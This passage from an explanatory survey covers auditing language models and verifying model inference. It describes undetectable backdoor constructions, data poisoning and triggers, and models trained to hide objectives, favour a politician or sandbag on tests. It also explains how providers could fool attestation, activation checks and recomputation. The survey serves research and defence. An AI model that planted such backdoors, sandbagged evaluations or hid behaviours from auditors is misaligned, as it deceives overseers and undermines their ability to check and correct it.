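which is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can be fairly confident that the model misbehaves on at most 0.1% of inputs. On a service with a million requests a day, that still allows 1,000 bad answers a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would take 3 million clean tests.

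The bound applies only to inputs chosen the same way as the test inputs. For example, three thousand clean answers to medical exam questions do not bound how often the model writes insecure code.

Frequency is also a poor measure of the danger from a backdoor. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a message contains a particular string of eight random lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so ordinary messages almost never contain the right one. The auditor would correctly conclude that the behaviour is extremely rare in ordinary traffic, but anyone who knows the string can trigger it at will.

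### A trigger that only one party can write

A fixed string is a fairly weak way to protect a backdoor, since anyone who sees it once can use it in other messages. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) replace the string with a digital signature in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a company called Snoogle to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past cases, but Snoogle wants to sell applicants a secret way to get approved.

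Only Snoogle has the secret key needed to sign messages. Its model treats part of each application as a message and some insignificant digits elsewhere in the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Otherwise, it decides as a clean model would.

The proof that the bank can't detect this is by contradiction. Suppose the bank had a practical method for finding an application on which the backdoored model and a clean one disagree. They disagree only on applications that contain a valid signature, so the method would produce valid signatures without the secret key. Signature schemes are designed to make such forgery infeasible. If the bank can't find such an application, every answer it gets matches the one a clean model would give, so no statistical analysis of the answers can help.

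This result is much stronger than showing that the trigger is rare, because sending more tests or choosing them more cleverly doesn't help an auditor who can't forge signatures. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

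Seeing some doctored applications doesn't help the bank create new ones, but the bank could resubmit those it has seen. An applicant who had bought Snoogle's service could expose Snoogle by giving the bank both the original and the doctored version of an application. The bank could submit both and see that a trivial edit turned a rejection into an approval. It would need several pairs, because ordinary classifiers also sometimes change their answers after tiny edits.

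The bank might also try to disable the backdoor without finding it. Further training may not work, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that ordinary training leaves unchanged. The bank could instead add random noise to several copies of each application and average the model's decisions, which disrupts triggers that depend on small edits. But this works only if the bank knows how large the edits can be, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

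A provider that runs the model itself can put the signature check in the serving software instead of the model. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an API that reveals the training data in response to any query with a valid signature and otherwise returns the model's normal answer. The paper uses it to show that queries alone can't verify differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model reveals about any one person's data. An auditor who inspected the weights wouldn't find this backdoor either.

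### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no practical test that uses only queries can distinguish the model from a clean one. It is white-box undetectable if no practical test can do so even when the auditor has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues claim only black-box undetectability for their signature construction in general, and they do not try to hide the signature check from someone who studies the network. Such a person could discover the backdoor but still couldn't trigger it.

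White-box results apply to much narrower classes of model. The same paper gives one for random feature networks, which have a single hidden layer. The trainer fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the last. A malicious trainer can instead draw the numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern in it, then add that pattern to any input to flip the answer. The proof assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points) cannot be solved efficiently. If so, the bank could check all the training data and every training step and still miss the backdoor, unless it also controlled the source of the random numbers.

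This construction has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the secret pattern. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that people who don't know the pattern can efficiently find changes that work even better, so the backdoor gives its owner little extra power.

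*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided that the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand, which a company might do to protect trade secrets. The proof needs one-way functions and a particularly strong kind of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of any two programs with the same size and behaviour.

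Their version for language models also assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. This is needed because text has no equivalent of a number's last digits, which the owner of a backdoor can alter without anyone noticing. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far too inefficient for practical use. An auditor who received an obfuscated language model would also have reason to be suspicious, since developers don't normally release models in this form.

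The 2026 result by Bogdanov and colleagues applies to deep networks and doesn't limit the auditor's computing power. The networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a table of random numbers that compresses n inputs into a smaller number, m, and stays fixed during training.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink the differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

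The backdoor is a secret pattern that the trainer can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. Honest random first layers also have such patterns, but finding one is thought to be infeasible. A malicious trainer instead chooses the pattern first and then draws random numbers that fit it. The resulting layer looks almost exactly like an honest one. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, any test's chance of flagging a backdoored network can exceed its false positive rate by at most √(m/n). If the first layer compresses its inputs 10,000-fold, this limit is about one percentage point. The limit holds without any cryptographic assumption. The proof needs one, again about lattices, only to show that nobody else can find an equally good pattern.

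This backdoor gives its owner less control than Snoogle's because it doesn't let the owner choose the model's answer. It makes two different inputs look alike to the model, which could help an altered image fool a matching system. The trainer could also use the pattern honestly, to prove later that it had trained the model. Training normally adjusts the first layer of today's language models, so they don't meet the first condition.

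### What the theorems leave open

These theorems show that a trainer with enough control could build a backdoor that auditors can't detect. They aren't evidence that any commercial model has one. Most backdoors that researchers have studied in language models are simpler. An attacker slips examples that pair a trigger with a bad answer into the training data, and the model learns the connection.

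*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning the training data can't produce the kind of secrecy that signatures provide. If training on labelled examples produces a model that recognises triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the trigger rule too. An attacker therefore can't use examples to plant a rule that nobody can learn from examples, such as whether a signature is valid.

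Kaneko tested this on four language models with between 7 and 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules that depended on a secret. When the rule was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together. When working out the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This result helps an honest developer that has caught an attacker using a backdoor and wants to know what else will trigger it. It is much less useful to an outside auditor, because the defender in the proof has the model's weights and a collection of inputs already labelled as triggers or harmless, while an auditor with output-only access may have no trigger at all. The result also concerns reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. It does not restrict a provider that edits the weights directly or adds a check to its serving software.

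Detecting an ordinary backdoor therefore depends largely on whether the auditor happens to send the right input. *Trust from afar*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measured how many queries an auditor needs to detect altered versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The alterations included fine-tuning, compression, backdoors and switching between models. The choice of test questions affected detection more than the type of alteration did. A backdoored version passed every ordinary set of questions, but one query exposed it when the auditor designed the questions with the trigger in mind. A version that switched models could pass tests made of repeated tokens but failed once the auditor added other kinds of question.

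The single-query result is a best case, because a real auditor wouldn't know what to look for. It suggests that ordinary backdoors are easy to detect once the coverage assumption holds. That wouldn't be true of a signature backdoor, because even an auditor who knew exactly how it worked couldn't write a query that triggered it.

### Looking for a hidden behaviour

Some researchers test auditors by giving them models with hidden behaviours to find. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes one such exercise, in which the model had learned to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that methods for interpreting a model's internal activity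 could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

Detection also depends heavily on what the auditor already knows. Lamerton and Roger tested models that secretly favoured one politician in certain conversations. Five questioning techniques detected nothing until the auditor knew which politician the models favoured, and even then none succeeded in more than 17% of attempts.

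*AuditBench* compares auditing methods on a larger scale, using 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, which it usually doesn't disclose when asked. The auditor is an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that questions the model and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues count the audit as a success if any guess is right. They ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

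The agent easily found behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation. It reliably identified flattery, for example, just by chatting with the model. But it rarely discovered that a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. A tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation helped. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent checked how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits of two models. The tool improves coverage because the model itself generates inputs that the auditor might not have thought of.

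Across all 56 models, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, then had the audited model continue them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. An outside auditor could use it without the weights, but only if the provider's API allowed such requests.

Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse than the best tools without such access. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For example, using chat alone, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 audits. A tool that picks out concepts from the model's internal activity raised this to eight, but two of the tools that needed no internal access raised it to 15. On the hardest group, most tools of either kind made the agent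 less successful, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

More access sometimes made results worse because the agent followed false leads. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the model then often confessed to faults it didn't have. The agent's overall success rate with this tool was only 22.3%. These figures reflect how well one small AI agent uses each tool, so a more capable auditor might benefit more from internal access.

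The success rates also don't measure false accusations. Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, and the agent knows it is looking for one. A regulator who checks many models, most of them probably clean, would need to know how often the agent reports a behaviour that isn't there.

### Models that hide what they can do

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, and a developer could use it to make a model with dangerous abilities look harmless. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two of them underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret password, which the red team could use to prove that the models had the hidden ability. The other three were benign, though two of these had odd behaviours meant to confuse the auditors.

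A separate blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It received the weights of all five and a smaller model that it knew to be honest. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

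| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Confidence after phase one | Confidence after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Someone flipping a coin for each model would do as badly or worse 19% of the time in the first phase and half the time in the second, so the results don't show that the team was worse than a guesser. Its high confidence still meant very little, though the game's scoring rules probably encouraged it to exaggerate.

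The team relied mostly on black-box methods in the first phase. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, so reading them revealed nothing suspicious. Changing the prompt didn't help either, because it often improved the benign models' scores as much as Cedar's. The team's AI tool for reading answers flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy as suspicious because it was so close to 50%. Yew was the trusted honest model padded with layers that did nothing, but the team expected a larger model to be more capable and took its ordinary failures as signs of deception.

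These methods had worked better in an earlier trial game with simpler models, where the team caught one of the two sandbagging models and accused none of the benign ones. An auditor who had tested the methods only on simple cases would have trusted them too much.

Access to the models' internal activity gave better evidence. The team used simple classifiers, called probes, to look for signs of deception in that activity. Cedar scored high on many tasks, but the team wasn't confident enough in the probes to change its verdict. This caution was understandable, since the probes also reacted to harmless habits such as Baobab's frequent double negatives.

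The most effective method in the second phase was to train a model on one correct worked answer and measure how much its test score improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tasks, which convinced the team that it was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 percentage points.

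Benign models sometimes improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. Training on one worked answer always removed the underperformance, but the size of the improvement didn't always show whether a model had been sandbagging. The score after training may be enough for a regulator who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be.

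The game is weak evidence about how much each kind of access helps. The same team worked on the same five models in both phases, so it may have improved partly because it had more time. The game and the trial game together covered only ten models and one team of auditors. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag for other reasons.

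An auditor who sees only the model's outputs couldn't have used the probes or the training. A regulator might get the weights from a provider and use both, but would still need evidence that customers' answers come from the same weights.

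## Evidence that ties an output to a particular computation

Output tests need many answers to estimate whether a provider is using the right weights. Other methods provide evidence about the computation behind a single answer by recording parts of that computation or repeating it.

Suppose a pharmacist asks an API how long a patient should wait between two medicines. The provider advertises Llama 3.1 8B with 16-bit weights and returns a 300-token answer that recommends six hours. The provider may have used a 4-bit copy to save money, and the pharmacist wants to know which version produced the answer.

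### A signed statement from the hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off area of a processor. The hardware prevents other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing what runs inside it. The environment can also produce an attestation.

Before sending the question, the pharmacist's software requests an attestation, which contains hashes of the program and weights in the protected area, signed with the chip's key. The software checks the signature, compares the hashes with those published for the advertised model, and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The question and answer travel through this connection, so the provider can't quietly send the question to another model.

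A 4-bit copy has a different hash from the original, however similar its answers are. The pharmacist can therefore establish which model answered without a reference model, special test questions or an estimate of honest variation. She also doesn't have to trust the model name the provider reports. Customers who check the attestation for their own connections don't need the same-service assumption either.

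In exchange, as Cai and colleagues point out, customers have to trust the hardware manufacturer. They also need a reliable source for the correct hashes, and serving software that outsiders can inspect. A hash of secret software would show only that the software hadn't changed.

In the April 2025 version of their study, Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slowed a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 processor. With one request at a time, throughput fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or about 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, it fell from 971 to 943, or about 3%. The wait for the first token rose by 9% with one request and 16% with 64. Commercial providers serve many customers at once and charge by the token, so the 3% figure is probably the most relevant to them.

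An attestation is only as reliable as the chip's defences, and the provider has physical control of the chip. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* names three well-known kinds of attack on processors. Rowhammer reads the same memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change. Fault injection disturbs a chip, for example through its power supply, to cause an error the attacker can use. Spectre leaks secrets by exploiting the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. An attacker who stole the signing key in one of these ways could sign a false attestation for the 4-bit copy.

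Cankaya's paper is a working draft from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute about how rival states could check each other's AI data centres. Cankaya doubts that governments would trust commercial chip makers to resist foreign governments, or even their own, and does not expect complete protection against physical tampering soon. The pharmacist's provider probably has far fewer resources than a state, so attestation could still be strong evidence in her case.

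### Protecting only the check

The largest models don't fit into the memory that one trusted environment can protect. AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, avoids this problem by running the model on ordinary processors and using protected hardware only to check parts of the work afterwards.

AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks. While answering the pharmacist, the provider records the numbers that pass from each block to the next and sends her their hashes. She later chooses a block to check. A protected processor at the provider's site loads that block's weights and recorded input, confirms that they match the earlier hashes, and repeats the calculation. It compares the result with the recorded output and sends her only a pass or fail result. The weights stay secret, so this could work for a closed model.

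A provider that used a substitute throughout would risk failing at any block, but a smaller alteration is easier to miss. If the provider has altered one of a model's 20 blocks, checking two random blocks of one answer finds the alteration 10% of the time. If the alteration persists across answers, checking two random blocks in each of 50 answers finds it 99.5% of the time.

The pharmacist still has to trust the protected processor, though that processor no longer has to hold the whole model. The check also relies on the honest-variation assumption again, because ordinary and protected processors round numbers differently. AFTUNE allows for this difference with a tolerance, which has to be tight enough to reject a 4-bit copy.

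### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof removes the same assumptions as attestation, but it could let the pharmacist rely on mathematics instead of trusting a chip's manufacturer. The provider would publish a commitment to the weights and, after answering, prove that those weights produced this answer from her question. She could verify the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation.

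Producing such a proof takes a lot of computation, because the provider has to express every operation in the model as equations and prove that they all hold. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to produce a proof for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the time for one prompt, while *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the time for one forward pass, which is a single run through the model.

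The difference matters because generating text normally takes one pass per token. If each proof takes 803 seconds, proofs for the pharmacist's 300 tokens would take 2.8 days. The actual time may be shorter, because a model can also process a finished answer in one pass, and a proof system could use this. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a 2025 system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights.

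More recent papers still describe the method as too slow for everyday use. Jin and colleagues write that leading systems need thousands of times the computing resources of ordinary inference. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) puts the provider's extra work at minutes per query. A provider might accept that for an occasional dispute, but is unlikely to accept it for every answer.

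Fairness proofs work in much the same way. The bank in the earlier example could commit to its loan model and prove that the model's approval gap on 2,000 agreed applications is at most 0.10. A small loan classifier involves far fewer calculations than a language model, so the proof should take much less computation. To protect customers, the bank would also have to prove that the same model made each of their decisions.

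### Evidence from inside the model

Some methods that need less computation require the provider to return a little information about the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. Sun and colleagues designed SVIP for online marketplaces where small companies rent out spare computing power. The marketplace trains two small networks, one for the provider to run and one for the customer, that work together properly only on activations from the advertised model.

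When the pharmacist asks her question, the provider feeds the model's last-layer activations into its small network and returns the result, about 4 kilobytes of data. Her network turns this into a prediction, which she compares with a value she calculates from her question and a secret the marketplace gave only to her. If the two are close enough, the answer passes.

The secret is essential because the provider could otherwise calculate the expected value itself and search for numbers that would produce it, without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against a version that had no secret.

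Sun and colleagues tested SVIP on five models with between 13 and 70 billion weights. It wrongly rejected 3.49% of honest providers' answers on average, and accepted fewer than 3% of answers when the provider used one of six smaller models. Each check took less than a hundredth of a second. If the pharmacist checks 20 answers and complains only if at least five fail, she will wrongly accuse an honest provider in about one of every 2,000 audits, assuming the errors are independent. A provider that always used one of the smaller models would almost certainly fail the audit.

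Every ordinary question is a test under SVIP, so the provider can't single out test questions for better service. The customer doesn't need a copy of the model, but she has to trust the marketplace, which trains the networks and holds the secrets.

The returned numbers also depend on the question, not the answer, so a provider could run the advertised model on the question to get them, then have a cheaper model write the answer.

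Baser and colleagues' method, TensorCommitments, commits the provider to a record of the activations so that the provider can't change it later. Suppose the record contains only the numbers 3 and 5, in positions 1 and 2. The provider finds a polynomial that passes through them, here f(X) = 2X + 1. It then publishes a commitment calculated from the value of f at a point that nobody is supposed to know. A trusted party chose this point in advance and published just enough information for the provider to calculate the commitment.

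To show later that position 1 contains 3, the provider computes

(f(X) − 3) / (X − 1) = 2

and uses the result to build a short proof. If it claimed that position 1 contained 4, the division would leave a remainder, and the provider couldn't build a valid proof. In a real audit, the pharmacist chooses some of the model's layers, and the provider reveals values from them with proofs like this one. Her computer can check the proofs without a powerful processor.

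For a Llama 2 model, this adds 0.97% to the provider's computing time, and the customer's check takes 0.12% as long as running the model. The method is fast partly because it uses polynomials with several variables, which match the shape of the model's data. With 4,096 values, using two variables instead of one reduced the time to find the polynomial from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds.

The commitment prevents the provider from revising the record after learning which layers the customer will check, which removes one part of the truthful-reporting assumption. However, the provider could have recorded the 4-bit copy's activations in the first place. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that commitment checks alone "do not establish provenance". Whether an audit catches a wrong computation depends on which layers the customer checks. Customers also have to trust that nobody kept the secret point,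 since anyone who knew it could forge proofs.

Karvonen and colleagues identify a broader problem with evidence from activations. A provider could write any text it liked, run the advertised model over it, and return matching activations. In the pharmacist's case, the provider could add a recommendation for a particular brand of medicine and still pass. The evidence would show that the model had processed the text, but not that the model had generated it.

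They argue that this trick wouldn't save a provider money, because the provider would still have to run the advertised model. But by their own figures, a model typically processes finished text three to five times as fast as it writes new text. If a substitute that costs a tenth as much to run wrote the answer and the advertised model only processed it, the provider would spend roughly 30% to 43% as much as if the advertised model had written it, which leaves a considerable incentive to cheat.

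### Repeating the calculation

A verifier with a trusted copy of the model can check the choice of words by repeating the calculation. This requires the provider to keep the question, the answer, the settings and the random seed (the number that determines all the random draws).

Many serving programs choose a token by multiplying random noise by the temperature, adding it to each token's score, and taking the highest total. Suppose the pharmacist's answer reaches the words "wait at least", and the model gives "four" a score of 2 and "six" a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it should choose "six" 27% of the time, so an auditor who sees only the word "six" learns very little. A verifier who has the seed for the noise can work out which word the model should have chosen this time.

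If the seed gives "four" noise of 0.30 and "six" noise of 0.10, the totals are 2.30 and 1.10. The provider's "six" is 1.20 short of the winning total, which suggests that another model or setting produced it. If the noise for "six" is instead 1.29, its total is 2.29, only 0.01 short. A small rounding difference on an honest provider's machine could easily have reversed the order.

Karvonen and colleagues use this shortfall as the score for each token. The score is zero when the provider's token matches the verifier's. They cap very large scores so that a few of them don't dominate the average. The verifier runs the whole answer through the model in one pass, using the provider's earlier tokens as context at every position, so one harmless difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

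Such differences occur because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order may depend on the processor and on how many other requests the machine is handling. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. At about 5% of the points they recorded, the answers split into two or more continuations. With a Llama model on their own machine, the answers split at 0.2% of points.

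Karvonen and colleagues measured normal variation by running honest copies on two types of Nvidia processor, with the work arranged in different ways. More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. They then set the threshold so that at most 1% of honest batches of tokens would fail.

At that false positive rate, the method identified a 4-bit copy almost perfectly from 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The output tests did much worse, often missing 4-bit copies even with 100 answers. But the batches contained tokens from many answers, so the pharmacist's single 300-token answer might be weaker evidence.

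Subtler changes took more text to detect. Detecting that the model's working memory of the conversation was stored in 8 bits took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. With a Qwen model on mixed hardware, the standard score couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the agreed 1.0. The main experiments didn't include 8-bit weights, which were the hardest change to detect with the output tests.

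Fixing the seed also makes the test harder to fool. Without a fixed seed, a verifier can only measure how likely the answer's tokens are on average. A provider with a 4-bit copy of the model could adjust the temperature until this average looked right, which reduced detection almost to chance. Adjusting the temperature didn't fool the test that used the seed.

Recomputation still requires a trusted reference and a judgement about how much honest providers' results can vary. One common serving program produced differences about as large as those from 8-bit working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main honest group, and note that users must decide whether to accept such differences. Refusing to accept them makes cheating easier to detect but would reject honest providers that use the program.

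If the provider can also return compressed activations, the verifier needs much less text. Using these activations, Karvonen and colleagues could identify a 4-bit copy almost perfectly from two tokens. Activations don't show who chose the words, so the activation check works best alongside the text check.

### Checking a random sample

Rinberg and colleagues apply recomputation to a provider's whole service. The provider logs every question, answer and seed, and an isolated server repeats a random sample of the calculations. The system is meant to stop an intruder who controls the provider's machines from stealing the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers, but it can also reveal a substitute model.

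If a substitute model writes 1% of the answers, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Recomputation can find evidence in individual answers, whereas the coin question needed about 300,000 answers to detect such a small share.

The test must also produce few false alarms. If 1% of honest answers fail the test, 460 answers will include about five false alarms and about five answers from the substitute. The verifier would need a stricter threshold, and probably longer answers, to tell the two apart.

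Rinberg and colleagues calculate that their system would limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of what an intruder could otherwise send, so stealing a model would take over 200 times as long. The paper reports the error rate for this result inconsistently, as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

Random sampling replaces the same-service assumption with four others:

- The log contains every answer exactly as the customer received it.
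- The provider can't predict which answers the server will check.
- The server runs the check honestly.
- Nobody has manipulated the random seeds.

If the provider runs the log and the server itself, outsiders must still trust the provider. Publishing hashes of the log would at least let outsiders detect later changes. The pharmacist could also compare her own copy of the answer with the logged one.

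Cankaya proposes that simple devices on the data centre's network cables, rather than the provider, create the record. They would copy the traffic and send hashes of it to the verifier, while the provider kept the data. The verifier would later choose samples at random, and computers with no outside connection would repeat the calculations behind them. Several independently made devices would check one another, so neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The plan also needs guards, inspections and an agreement that lets the verifier install equipment. These requirements are plausible in an arms-control treaty but excessive for a pharmacist.

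### A deliberately fragile watermark

Rinberg and colleagues compare their method to an extremely brittle watermark. All text honestly generated with the model counts as marked, and any departure from the model's own output breaks the mark. The seed works much like a watermark key.

Recomputation can identify a model when ordinary watermarks can't, partly because an ordinary watermark depends on the key, not the model. A verifier who repeats the calculation uses the claimed model's own scores, so a substitute with different scores will eventually choose tokens that don't match.

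Because the method is fragile, it is suitable for checking an answer taken straight from a log but not for finding AI-written text online, where somebody may have edited the words and nobody knows the original question. A provider can use this method together with an ordinary watermark, but the verifier then needs the watermark's key as well, because the watermark also affects which tokens the software chooses.

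### What the evidence must cover

A provider can use the right weights and still not deliver the promised service. A hidden system prompt could tell the genuine Llama model to recommend a particular brand. A router could send the pharmacist's next question to a machine without attestation, and a filter could rewrite the answer after the model finishes. The provider should therefore commit to its system prompts, routing rules, filters, serving software and sampling settings as well as its weights, and the evidence should link all of these to the answer.

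Any claim about how the model behaves also still depends on the coverage assumption. A provider can commit to a model with a backdoor and then truthfully prove that this model wrote every answer. The proof would still be useful because it would connect the results of a separate safety test to the model that customers use.

Nearly all of these methods require the provider to cooperate by installing suitable hardware, returning extra data or keeping logs and seeds. An auditor who can't persuade a provider to do this needs a contract or a law that requires it. Cai and colleagues think the main obstacle to attestation is getting providers to adopt it.

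Protected hardware is the furthest along in practice. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors support it, and Jin and colleagues point to growing use of protected computing on Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS, though support on AI processors is inconsistent. Even where this hardware is available, a model provider may not give its customers attestations. TensorCommitments and the recomputation method are available as open-source software, and the recomputation software is for vLLM, a widely used serving program. Cankaya's system is still a proposal.

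An auditor can already use one form of recomputation without the provider's help. Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so the provider doesn't need to share a seed. An auditor can send greedy queries to any company that serves an open model and repeat them on a trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on several providers of Llama 3.1 8B. But like the output tests, this check depends on the same-service assumption.
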